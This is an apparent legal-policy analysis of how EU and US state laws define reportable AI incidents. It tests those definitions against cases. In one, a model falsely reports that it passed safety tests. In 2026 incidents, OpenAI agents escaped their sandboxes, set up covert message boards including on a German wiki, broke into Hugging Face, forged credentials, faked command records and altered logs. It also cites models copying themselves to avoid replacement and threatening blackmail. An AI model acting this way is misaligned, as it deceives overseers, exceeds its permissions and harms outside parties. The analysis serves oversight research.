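The Guidelines state the AI Office's view that the duty also covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, which are not in Article 3(49). These include cyberattacks and the exfiltration of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The Commission reasons that such breaches may affect two other duties in Article 55, to manage systemic risks and to keep the model secure.

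The Guidelines set out the interpretation the Commission will base its enforcement on. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

### What signatories of the Code must report

The other document is the Code of Practice. Commitment 9 in its safety and security chapter covers serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

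Signatories first have to find incidents, and the Code refers them to the methods they use to monitor a model after release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists user feedback, bug bounties, privacy-preserving logs, and monitoring of social media and code repositories among these methods. Signatories must also review police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must tell users, and companies that build on the model, how to report an incident.

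Most of these methods suit models that customers are already using and would be much less help in finding an incident in a private test. But the Code requires signatories to keep track of relevant information beforehand, because evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident.

The Code then sorts incidents into four classes, with deadlines for the first report that range from two to fifteen days.

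| Class in the Code | Match in Article 3(49) | Reportable without a listed harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | (b) | No |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights and cyberattacks | None | Yes |
| Death | (a) | No |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | (a), (c) and (d) | No |

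A signatory must report an event if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the event, even if it is not sure. This lower standard applies only to whether the model caused the event, and the event itself must have happened.

Cybersecurity breaches are the only class of reportable incident that requires no death, injury, damage or infringement of rights. The Code defines exfiltration as an unauthorised person, or the model itself, accessing the model's weights or associated assets in their secure storage or transferring them out of it. Access is enough, even if nobody has run the stolen copy. The closest reporting trigger for reactors is serious degradation of a main safety barrier, which an operator must report even if no radioactive material has escaped.

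The Code and the Guidelines differ slightly on what else the class covers. The Guidelines refer to breaches related to the model or its infrastructure, which most naturally means attacks on the developer. Under the Code, a signatory considers whether its model's involvement led to a breach, which also covers a model that breaks into somebody else's computers.

Under the Code's glossary, however, the Act's definition prevails wherever a term in the Code conflicts with it, and Article 3(49) does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A signatory could therefore argue that a theft of weights is not a serious incident until one of the four harms follows, and that the Code merely sets a deadline for breaches that qualify on other grounds. The Guidelines support the opposite reading, but a court would not have to follow them. Neither the Code nor the Guidelines defines a "serious" breach.

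The Code does not require a separate report for a near miss, which it defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialised but did not. If a serious incident later occurs, the signatory's report must include any related pattern it has found, such as data on near misses. A near miss can also require a signatory to reassess its safety framework. If the signatory then changes the framework, it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days, with an account of what changed and why. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss indirectly, some time after the event.

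### Companies outside the Code

A company that does not sign the Code is not bound by its list of classes and deadlines, but Article 55(1)(c) still applies. The European Commission instead expects the company to tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code.

A developer that has not signed the Code therefore has less freedom than the word "voluntary" suggests. If it allowed itself thirty days to report a stolen model, it would have to explain why that was adequate when signatories have five days. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the developer works. The Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and may count their commitments in their favour when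 it sets a fine.

The Commission's view that the duty covers cybersecurity breaches also applies to developers that have not signed the Code, because it is an interpretation of the Act, not the Code. The Commission can also give the Code general validity across the EU through an implementing act.

### A death, a theft and a deception

Suppose that a man dies by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot that encouraged him. Death is a listed harm, so only the chatbot's role in it is in doubt. He may have been ill for years, and nobody can be certain what he would have done otherwise, but a reasonable suspicion of a link is enough for a signatory to report. The definition covers indirect causes, so the death can count even though he made the final decision himself. Even if the company never intended the chatbot for people in crisis, it can reasonably foresee that they will use it.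 If the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider should report the death. Article 73 would apply only if the chatbot were part of a high-risk system.

Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights from a company's servers, and there is no sign that anyone has used them. Nobody has died or fallen ill, and no infrastructure has failed. The theft does not fit well as harm to property either, because the test in the draft guidance is whether the owner can still use the property for its purpose, and the company still has a working model. The theft is probably not reportable on the text of Article 3(49) alone, but it is reportable under the Code and under the Commission's reading of the Act.

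The Commission's position is the stronger one on policy grounds. A company cannot recall stolen weights, and whoever has them can run the model without the company's safeguards. If the duty to report began only with the first attack using the stolen copy, the report would come too late for the authorities to prepare. But a provider outside the Code that withheld a report would have a respectable argument in court.

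In the third case, a developer uses a new model internally to write and test software. The model reports that a set of safety tests has passed when it actually skipped them. An engineer notices a week later and corrects the problem, and no harm results. This fits the draft guidance's idea of a malfunction because the model did not work as intended. The Code's glossary also defines deception, and includes models that underperform on purpose when they detect an evaluation. But Commitment 9 has no class for deception itself. Unless the deception leads to a breach or one of the listed harms, it is at most a near miss, and the developer does not have to report it as a serious incident.

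The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes the same gap, noting that unintended model behaviour with no concrete consequence "has no obvious reporting clock". OpenAI did file a report on the wiki incident, though neither the company nor the Commission has said which obligation the report came under. The Guidelines also state that the AI Office "expects proactive reporting" from providers of models with systemic risk. This expectation concerns cooperation in general, and the Guidelines do not list events that should prompt a report.

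### Testing before release

The deceptive model raises a further problem because its developer had not released it. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development activity on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service (Article 2(8)). The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) has a similar exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

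This became a practical question in the summer of 2026. The OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during tests.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, so Article 2(8) applies. Küsters also reads Article 55(1)(c) as applying only to models on the market. Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities before release. In aviation, by contrast, independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations.

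One of several counterarguments is that the exemption ends earlier than Küsters supposes. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines cases where a company's staff use a model that it has not released. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. According to a summary of the analysis by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Article 2(8) covers only the time before any deployment, internal or external. Planning, experiments and training would be exempt, but the exemption would end once employees started to rely on the model for their work.

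Pistillo treats this as an open question, partly because of a second exemption in Article 2(6), which excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company could invoke it for a model that only helps to build other models, but less easily for one that also drafts contracts for the legal department.

The Commission's Guidelines support part of this argument. Their examples of placing a model on the market include using it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A model that writes and tests the code of a commercial product could qualify, but one that is only taking an examination in a sealed test environment is much less likely to.

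A different argument relies on a model's lifecycle, which the Commission considers to begin with the main training run. The Guidelines require "governance mitigations" throughout that lifecycle, and the Code counts incident reporting among them. If a developer later releases a model, events before the release are part of the lifecycle of a model that the Act covers. But this argument does not cover a model that the developer never releases. It also leaves unclear when the developer would have had to report, since it might not have decided whether to release the model when the incident occurred.

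The last argument relies on an exception in Article 2(8), which does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. An agent that attacks a real company is operating outside the laboratory, but the Act uses this phrase for planned trials, in which a provider takes a system outside the laboratory to gather data, and an escape is not planned. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. That is a sound objection to the result, but it does not show which words of the Act require a report.

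The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the EU will have to update the Act if the exemption really is that broad.

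The AI Office has sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In its first round of requests, the Commission asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The requests show that the AI Office considers containment during testing to be within its remit, but they do not establish that either company had a duty to report.

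Küsters proposes that the Commission clarify how developers should report serious incidents that arise in tests before release, possibly through the Code or guidance on Article 55. Either would be quicker than amending the Act. But if Article 2(8) exempts such tests, neither document could override it, and a developer that had not signed the Code could still decline to report.

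## What makes an AI incident reportable under US state laws

California's trigger, like the EU's, depends mostly on harm. Under SB 53, whose text AGORA reproduces, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, if someone is killed or injured as a result
- harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
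- a death or injury caused by losing control of a frontier model
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone is harmed. New York and Illinois use the same four clauses, so frontier developers will report incidents under one definition in all three states once the two newer reporting duties apply.

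### Stolen weights and loss of control

Suppose again that an intruder copies a model's weights and there is no sign that anyone has used them. A signatory of the EU's Code of Practice would have to report the theft. California requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, and the developer may struggle to find out whether it has. The thief can run the copy on private computers where the developer has no logs, and the developer would have to trace an injury somewhere in the world to that copy.

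The clause doesn't specify who takes the weights, so it seems to cover a model that copies itself out of the company's servers. The developer would still have to report this only if someone is hurt.

The clause on weights applies if even one person is injured, and the injury need not be serious. Financial loss doesn't count, so the clause would apply if a robot running on a stolen model broke a worker's wrist, but not if thieves used the same model to take $500 million from bank accounts.

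The clause on loss of control has the same injury test, but SB 53 does not define loss of control. The term could be read narrowly, to mean that a model is acting on its own and its developer cannot stop it, or broadly enough to cover any harmful behaviour that the developer did not intend and no person was directly supervising. The difference matters in cases like that of the man who died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him. Nobody stole the chatbot's weights, and one death is far below the level of a catastrophe, so California's definition covers his death only if the chatbot's behaviour counts as a loss of control.

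The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out in its comments on a proposed federal framework for AI that there is also no agreed method of evaluating loss of control. A developer therefore has neither a legal definition nor a standard test for determining whether it has lost control of a model.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The clause on catastrophic risk has no injury test of its own. It depends on a separate definition, which is narrow in several ways. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. And in that incident the model must be doing one of three things:

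- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is either a cyberattack or, if a human did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evading the control of its developer or user

If an attacker made a poison gas with expert help from a chatbot and killed or seriously injured 40 people, a strict reading of the definition would exclude the attack, because a risk of more than 50 casualties had not materialised. The other clauses would not cover it either, because the attacker used an ordinary account, nobody accessed or altered the weights, and the model did what its user asked. The words "harm resulting from" leave some room for a looser reading, which would count any harm from an event that could have caused more than 50 casualties.

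The staff who analysed the bill for legislators may have had the looser reading in mind. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives an example of a critical incident that a developer would have to report to the police: the discovery that its model helped develop a bioweapon. If nobody has released the weapon, no harm has resulted, and it is hard to find a clause in the definition that covers the discovery.

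The harm must come from a single incident, so a model that helped with thousands of separate frauds would not qualify merely because the losses totaled more than $1 billion. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage, according to the committee's analysis, so a hack that reduced the victim's market value by $5 billion but did little other damage would not qualify.

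The list of conduct excludes many accidents. Suppose a model that runs a chemical plant opens the wrong valve by mistake and 60 workers die. The model has not helped anyone make a weapon or carried out a cyberattack, and a human who made the same mistake would not normally be guilty of murder or assault. If the model was trying to follow its instructions, it has not evaded anyone's control either. The developer would have to report the accident only if it counted as a loss of control.

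The word "foreseeable" could exclude still more incidents. A reactor operator may have to report an unanalyzed condition because nobody considered it beforehand. In California, a developer could argue that a wholly new kind of disaster did not come from a foreseeable risk. The argument would often fail, since a court could ask what a careful developer should have foreseen rather than what this one did.

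SB 53 also excludes risk from information that a model outputs, if people could find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). It excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### A model that deceives its developer

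The deception clause in SB 53 is the law's nearest equivalent to the reactor triggers, because it can require a report when nothing has been damaged and nobody hurt. But an event must meet all five of the clause's conditions to be reportable under it. These conditions can be applied to the earlier example of a developer whose model, while working on internal software, reports that a set of safety tests has passed when it skipped them.

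The model must have used "deceptive techniques", which SB 53 does not define. A false report by the model might be a deception or just an error. The best evidence is the record of the commands the model ran, the files it wrote and any reasoning it put into words. It would be hard to call a file of invented test results an error, but there was no deception if the model misread a message and took the tests to be complete.

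The deception must also be directed against the frontier developer. This is usually easy to judge because the developer knows who was running the model, and in this case its own engineers were. The clause would not apply if a bank used the same model and the model gave the bank's engineers a false test report, however serious the consequences. It also would not apply if the model deceived another company or a member of the public.

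The purpose of the deception must be to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The clause does not seem to require success, so an attempt that an engineer caught at once could qualify. But the developer must judge what the model was trying to do. The model may have skipped the tests to avoid a check that would have stopped it, or only because they were slow. The engineers could look for clues in its written reasoning, or repeat the task with faster tests and see whether it still skipped them. They would also need to decide whether the tests counted as a control. A large developer's safety framework offers some help, because it must describe how the developer manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use.

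Behaviour in an evaluation is exempt only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers often build scenarios that tempt a model to deceive them, and without the exemption developers might have to report their successful experiments. The best evidence of what an evaluation was designed to elicit is the test plan, particularly if it was written before the test. A test of a model's hacking skills is not designed to elicit deception, so a model that deceived its developer's monitors during one could still meet this condition. The software in the example was ordinary work, so the exemption does not apply.

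The last condition, that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to judge. One engineer might argue that a model that fakes a safety check could do the same when lives depend on it, while another might answer that a faked software test shows nothing about whether the model could contribute to 50 deaths. SB 53 gives no baseline for measuring the increase and no figure for "materially". A large developer can refer only to the thresholds it chose for its own safety framework, and a smaller one may have no framework.

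The skipped tests would therefore probably go unreported. They meet the conditions on the target and the setting, and may meet those on deception and purpose, but a developer could reasonably conclude that they do not demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe.

The committee's analysis describes several real cases to explain why people worry about losing control of AI:

- GPT-4, during testing, tried to hire a human to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off a website, and claimed to have poor eyesight.
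- A model that was due for replacement copied its code onto the computer meant for its successor.
- Models that were losing at chess tried to hack the opposing program.
- Claude 4 indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement.

None of these cases clearly meets the clause. GPT-4 lied to an outsider, the chess programs were opponents rather than the developer's controls, and the other two cases come from experiments designed to test what a model would do when it faced replacement. Little of the existing evidence about deceptive models would therefore have reached the state through this clause. That doesn't show that the exemption is wrong, since the researchers published the results anyway.

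The developer makes the initial judgement on all five conditions, and it usually has all the evidence. It must give its reasons in the report if it decides that an event qualifies, but the reporting section does not require it to explain a decision that an event doesn't qualify. Cal OES must review the reports it receives from developers, but that section gives it no power to define terms such as "deceptive techniques". A disagreement could reach a court if the state sought a penalty for a missing report.

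Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. A deception that fell short of the clause could appear in a summary if it led the developer to assess that risk.

### New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in almost the same way, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden, describes the Illinois law as part of an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. The amendment to New York's RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026) in January, repeats California's four clauses and its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. So does the enrolled text of the Illinois law, from the Illinois General Assembly. Both keep the three excluded sources of risk, and neither makes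 the theft of a model more reportable than it is in California.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and describes them all as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Most of the differences that affect what developers have to report are outside the definition of an incident.

New York and Illinois require a report once a developer knows enough to have a "reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred, while California's duty begins when the developer discovers the incident. The developer of the model that skipped its tests might not be certain that the model had deceived anyone. In New York or Illinois, the developer would still have to report if the facts supported a reasonable belief that every condition in the clause was met, including the increase in catastrophic risk.

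New York's act applies only to models with a link to the state and exempts academic research by accredited universities there. SB 53 has no such exemption and is not expressly limited to California, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

The more important difference is that the New York office that receives the reports can make rules. It may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency, and the act does not limit these to information about the aftermath of an incident. The office could perhaps require reports of stolen weights or near misses without changing the definition of a critical safety incident. A developer might object that this would defeat the legislature's choice of a narrow definition, so the extent of the power is uncertain.

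New York's law also protects a large developer's right to argue that someone or something else may be responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe this as an attempt to soften the liability that a report might bring. The concern arises partly from the definition of a reportable incident, because if most such incidents involve death or injury, a company that files a report links its product to a death or injury.

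### The broader definitions of 2024 and 2025

California and New York both passed bills with much broader triggers before they settled on this one. California's was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the state's Attorney General. This meant an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through any of the following:

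- a model autonomously behaving in a way that no user requested
- the theft, misuse, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm

The critical harms included mass casualties from weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with limited oversight, if the same conduct by a human would have been a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The chemical plant accident could have qualified if the model's mistake amounted to gross negligence. A final category covered other harms of comparable severity.

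New York's bill, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used a similar list. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the "safety incidents" that developers had to report included any known case of critical harm. Autonomous behaviour, theft or escape of weights, critical failures of controls and unauthorised use also counted if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*.

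Both bills therefore covered autonomous behaviour and failed controls even when nobody was harmed. But neither made every such event reportable, because the developer still had to judge whether the event was relevant to the risk of a very large harm.

The two bills word that test differently. Suppose a model breaks out of a test environment and its developer shuts it down an hour later. The breakout has revealed an existing danger but left the world no more dangerous than before. Under SB 1047, the developer could argue that the incident had not *increased* any risk. Under New York's original wording, the incident only had to provide evidence of an increased risk. The present clause on deception is closer to the New York wording, since it applies to behaviour that "demonstrates" an increase.

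The table shows how the definitions treat events in which nobody has come to harm.

| Event | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Present law in the three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Reportable if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it is demonstrable evidence of increased risk | Not reportable |
| Autonomous behaviour that no user requested | Same test | Same test | Reportable only if it meets the clause on deception |
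| Critical failure of controls | Same test | Same test | Reportable only if it meets the clause on deception |
| Unauthorised use of a model | Same test, and the use must be to cause or enable critical harm | Same test | Not reportable |

When New York adopted California's definitions in 2026, it removed almost every reporting trigger that could apply before anyone was harmed. The amendment also lowered the number of casualties in the definition of a catastrophe from at least 100 to more than 50. The lower number alone would have made more events reportable, but removing the triggers matters far more for reporting.

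### Why the definition became narrower

An earlier version of SB 53 covered more incidents. The committee's analysis of September 11, 2025 lists the changes that the bill's supporters had accepted "to address opposition concerns", including narrowing some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The analysis doesn't record who asked for this or why.

The opponents' letter that the committee reprints doesn't give the reason either. In it, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups object to the penalties, the inflexible deadline and the danger that the state might leak sensitive information, but not to the definition of an incident. Newsom's message explaining his veto of SB 1047 doesn't give the reason either, at least in the long extract that the committee quotes. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost rather than by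 how people would use them, and also wrote that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

The trade groups make one argument that would support a harm requirement, although they make it about the bill's whistleblower protections. They ask for a "brightline threshold" so that companies know which activities are covered, and point out that researchers working on new technology may disagree about what is risky. Death and injury are a much clearer threshold than increased risk. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that lists the RAISE Act among the worst state AI policies, also complains, more generally, that reporting requirements in state AI laws are unclear.

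This argument has some force against the broader definitions. An AI agent that books a trip or repairs a program takes many steps that its user never requested, so the words "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" could cover much of its normal work. Whether that behaviour was reportable would then depend on whether it had increased the risk of a critical harm, and developers have no agreed way to measure that.

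New York seems to have narrowed its definition of an incident mainly for consistency with California. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the bill as a condition of signing it, and much of its text was replaced with that of California's similar law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the removal of an audit requirement to negotiations with "heavy industry influence". That is evidence that companies shaped the final law, but not that they asked for the narrower definition.

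Critics can point out that three of SB 53's four incident clauses apply only after someone has been harmed. According to the California legislative committee's analysis, incident reporting should allow the state to identify and mitigate potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which is a fair description of its incident reporting provisions.

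The argument for a clear line also doesn't explain the treatment of stolen weights. A theft may be hard to detect, but once a developer has found one, it doesn't need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe or work out what a model intended. The legislature could have made theft itself reportable and kept the harm requirement for less definite events. The harm requirement makes the clause harder to apply, because the developer must also find out whether the theft led to an injury.

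*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) raises a different objection, that the laws cover only developers of frontier models when incidents involving other models matter too. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang find this result more worrying than the escape of OpenAI's models that summer. If such a worm ran on a model below the threshold of 10^26 operations, the state laws would not require any developer to report it, even if it killed someone.

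California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. For now, California and Illinois encourage but do not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller models. New York's act has no such provision.

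## Two OpenAI incidents of 2026 tested against the laws

In the spring of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI took over a dormant German wiki, and in July OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, running commands on a computer. No account of either incident mentions an injury, so whether OpenAI had to report them depends on the least settled parts of the EU and state rules.

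### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a flawed program, and the agent has to exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. It left off many of the safeguards it uses on its commercial products so that it could measure the most its models could do. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

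Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). That article summarises an investigation by two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, which received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work from OpenAI.

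The behaviour began two months earlier, during training. On May 12 an agent left a note for other agents on an internal service that the sandboxes shared, and agents came to use the service as a message board. On May 26 an agent reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both in late May. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On July 4 the agents' traffic brought the shared service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and resumed testing. By July 8 the agents had a new board and had reached the internet again.

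Over the next few days the agents broke into Hugging Face, which they thought might hold answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and 700 of them joined the attack. Many had already obtained the hidden string they needed by cheating, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they got it, so they kept looking for ways to trick the program.

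Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described a log of more than 17,000 events and unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public and had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and said a week later that they had also got into four accounts on other companies' services.

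### The German wiki

Outside researchers made the wiki incident public on September 4. They had documented more than 15,000 edits made by OpenAI agents since mid-May on DseWiki, a German-language programming site (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). The Next Web reports roughly 18,000 posts over two months. The agents used the site to pass messages to one another.

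Reuters reported, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI confirmed the incident on September 5 and said that such events needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Four days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites.

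The company gave two explanations for its silence. The first was that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared". A reactor operator could not omit a scram for that reason, because the NRC compares similar reports to find patterns. The second, quoted by CTech, was that the industry lacks a "clear standard for how to report misalignment" (behaviour that a developer did not intend). Neither industry practice nor the law provides such a standard.

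### California's threshold decision

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told the August 10 hearing that the Hugging Face hack fell below SB 53's threshold. A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

That aim is sensible, because AI companies suffer the same stolen passwords and leaked customer records as other companies, and the state would learn little about AI from reports of these. The agency's reason explains why the law needs a threshold, but not why this incident fell below it, since the AI company's own models carried out the attack.

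Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told the hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when the legislature passed it. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". With a definition this narrow, a developer that files nothing may have had no reportable incident or may have ignored one, and it is hard for the state to tell which.

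State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. In July he defended SB 53 in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* as a strong law that would need further work. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, because the agents behaved in ways that no user had requested and OpenAI's technical controls failed, and both were among that bill's grounds for a report. But the incident would also have had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Wiener could argue that it did because the agents held powerful credentials at two companies for several days, while OpenAI could answer that they were only trying to pass a test.

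Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now also wants SB 53 strengthened.

### The four clauses applied to Hugging Face

Three of SB 53's four clauses do not apply because the harm they require did not occur. The clauses on stolen weights and on loss of control require a death or injury, so the latter does not apply even though OpenAI's own description of "dangerous actions that no human directed" is good evidence that it lost control. The clause on catastrophic risk requires harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and nothing close to that occurred. The agents' conduct otherwise fits the definition of catastrophic risk in two ways, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

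The remaining clause, on deception, excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym measures hacking. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also concludes that the exclusion arguably does not apply. KQED described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local also described the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

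OpenAI could reply that the test invited some trickery, because it had asked its models to defeat computer defences by complicated means. But the test invited them to attack sample programs, not OpenAI's own systems. Either way, the exclusion could not cover the first message board or the first internet access, because these happened in training runs.

If the exclusion does not apply, the other conditions matter. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood later found that some had. Agents found a way to make the record of their work show one command while they ran another, and more than 96 transcripts contained false output of this kind. They also altered some logs, though not the logs the transcripts came from.

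It is less clear that the agents were deceiving OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. All the false output the investigators saw was easy to notice and seemed experimental. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scoring program, and according to Greenblatt they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI might argue that a scorer is a marking tool rather than a control. It would be harder to dismiss the record of an agent's actions in this way, since people need it to find out what the agent did.

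A simpler argument is that agents used deception on July 13, when they forged administrator credentials for OpenAI's internal service. A forged credential is a false claim of identity meant to get past an access control. SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques". If the phrase can include deceiving a computer, the forgery looks like deception of the developer's controls, but the case is much weaker if a person must be deceived.

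The last condition is that the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to meet. They argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises its potential for harm, and an intrusion with limited financial cost and no injuries is far less serious than mass casualties.

The other side can cite OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", wrote that its models are reaching a level of capability that "could allow for real loss of control", and put its largest planned training run on hold. One of the outside investigators also called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. These reactions suggest that informed people came away thinking the danger was greater than they had assumed. But a greater danger of losing control of a model does not necessarily mean a greater danger of 50 deaths, which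 is the risk that matters under SB 53.

Cal OES may therefore have reached the right answer, but the claim that SB 53 exempts evaluations cannot justify it. The state also gave its view before most of the public evidence about false records appeared. OpenAI staff had described the agents' message board at a conference on August 5, and Snow spoke on August 10, but the reports from OpenAI and the two nonprofits did not come out until August 26.

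Arnold and Llerena object that a developer or the state often cannot tell whether a model was being deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, until somebody has investigated. They think a report should help to answer those questions, but SB 53 requires the answers before any report is due.

The wiki incident fits the clause less well. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover it. The agents got around a restriction on communicating, but they did so on a website that anyone could read, and there is no public evidence that they misled OpenAI about it.

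### The EU filing and the Commission's inquiry

Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission about the wiki. He said such reports "are not just a tick-box" and that a company has to be precise about the measures it plans to take. He would not say when the report arrived. The AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the date would show whether OpenAI reported the incident when its officials learned of it or only after the press did.

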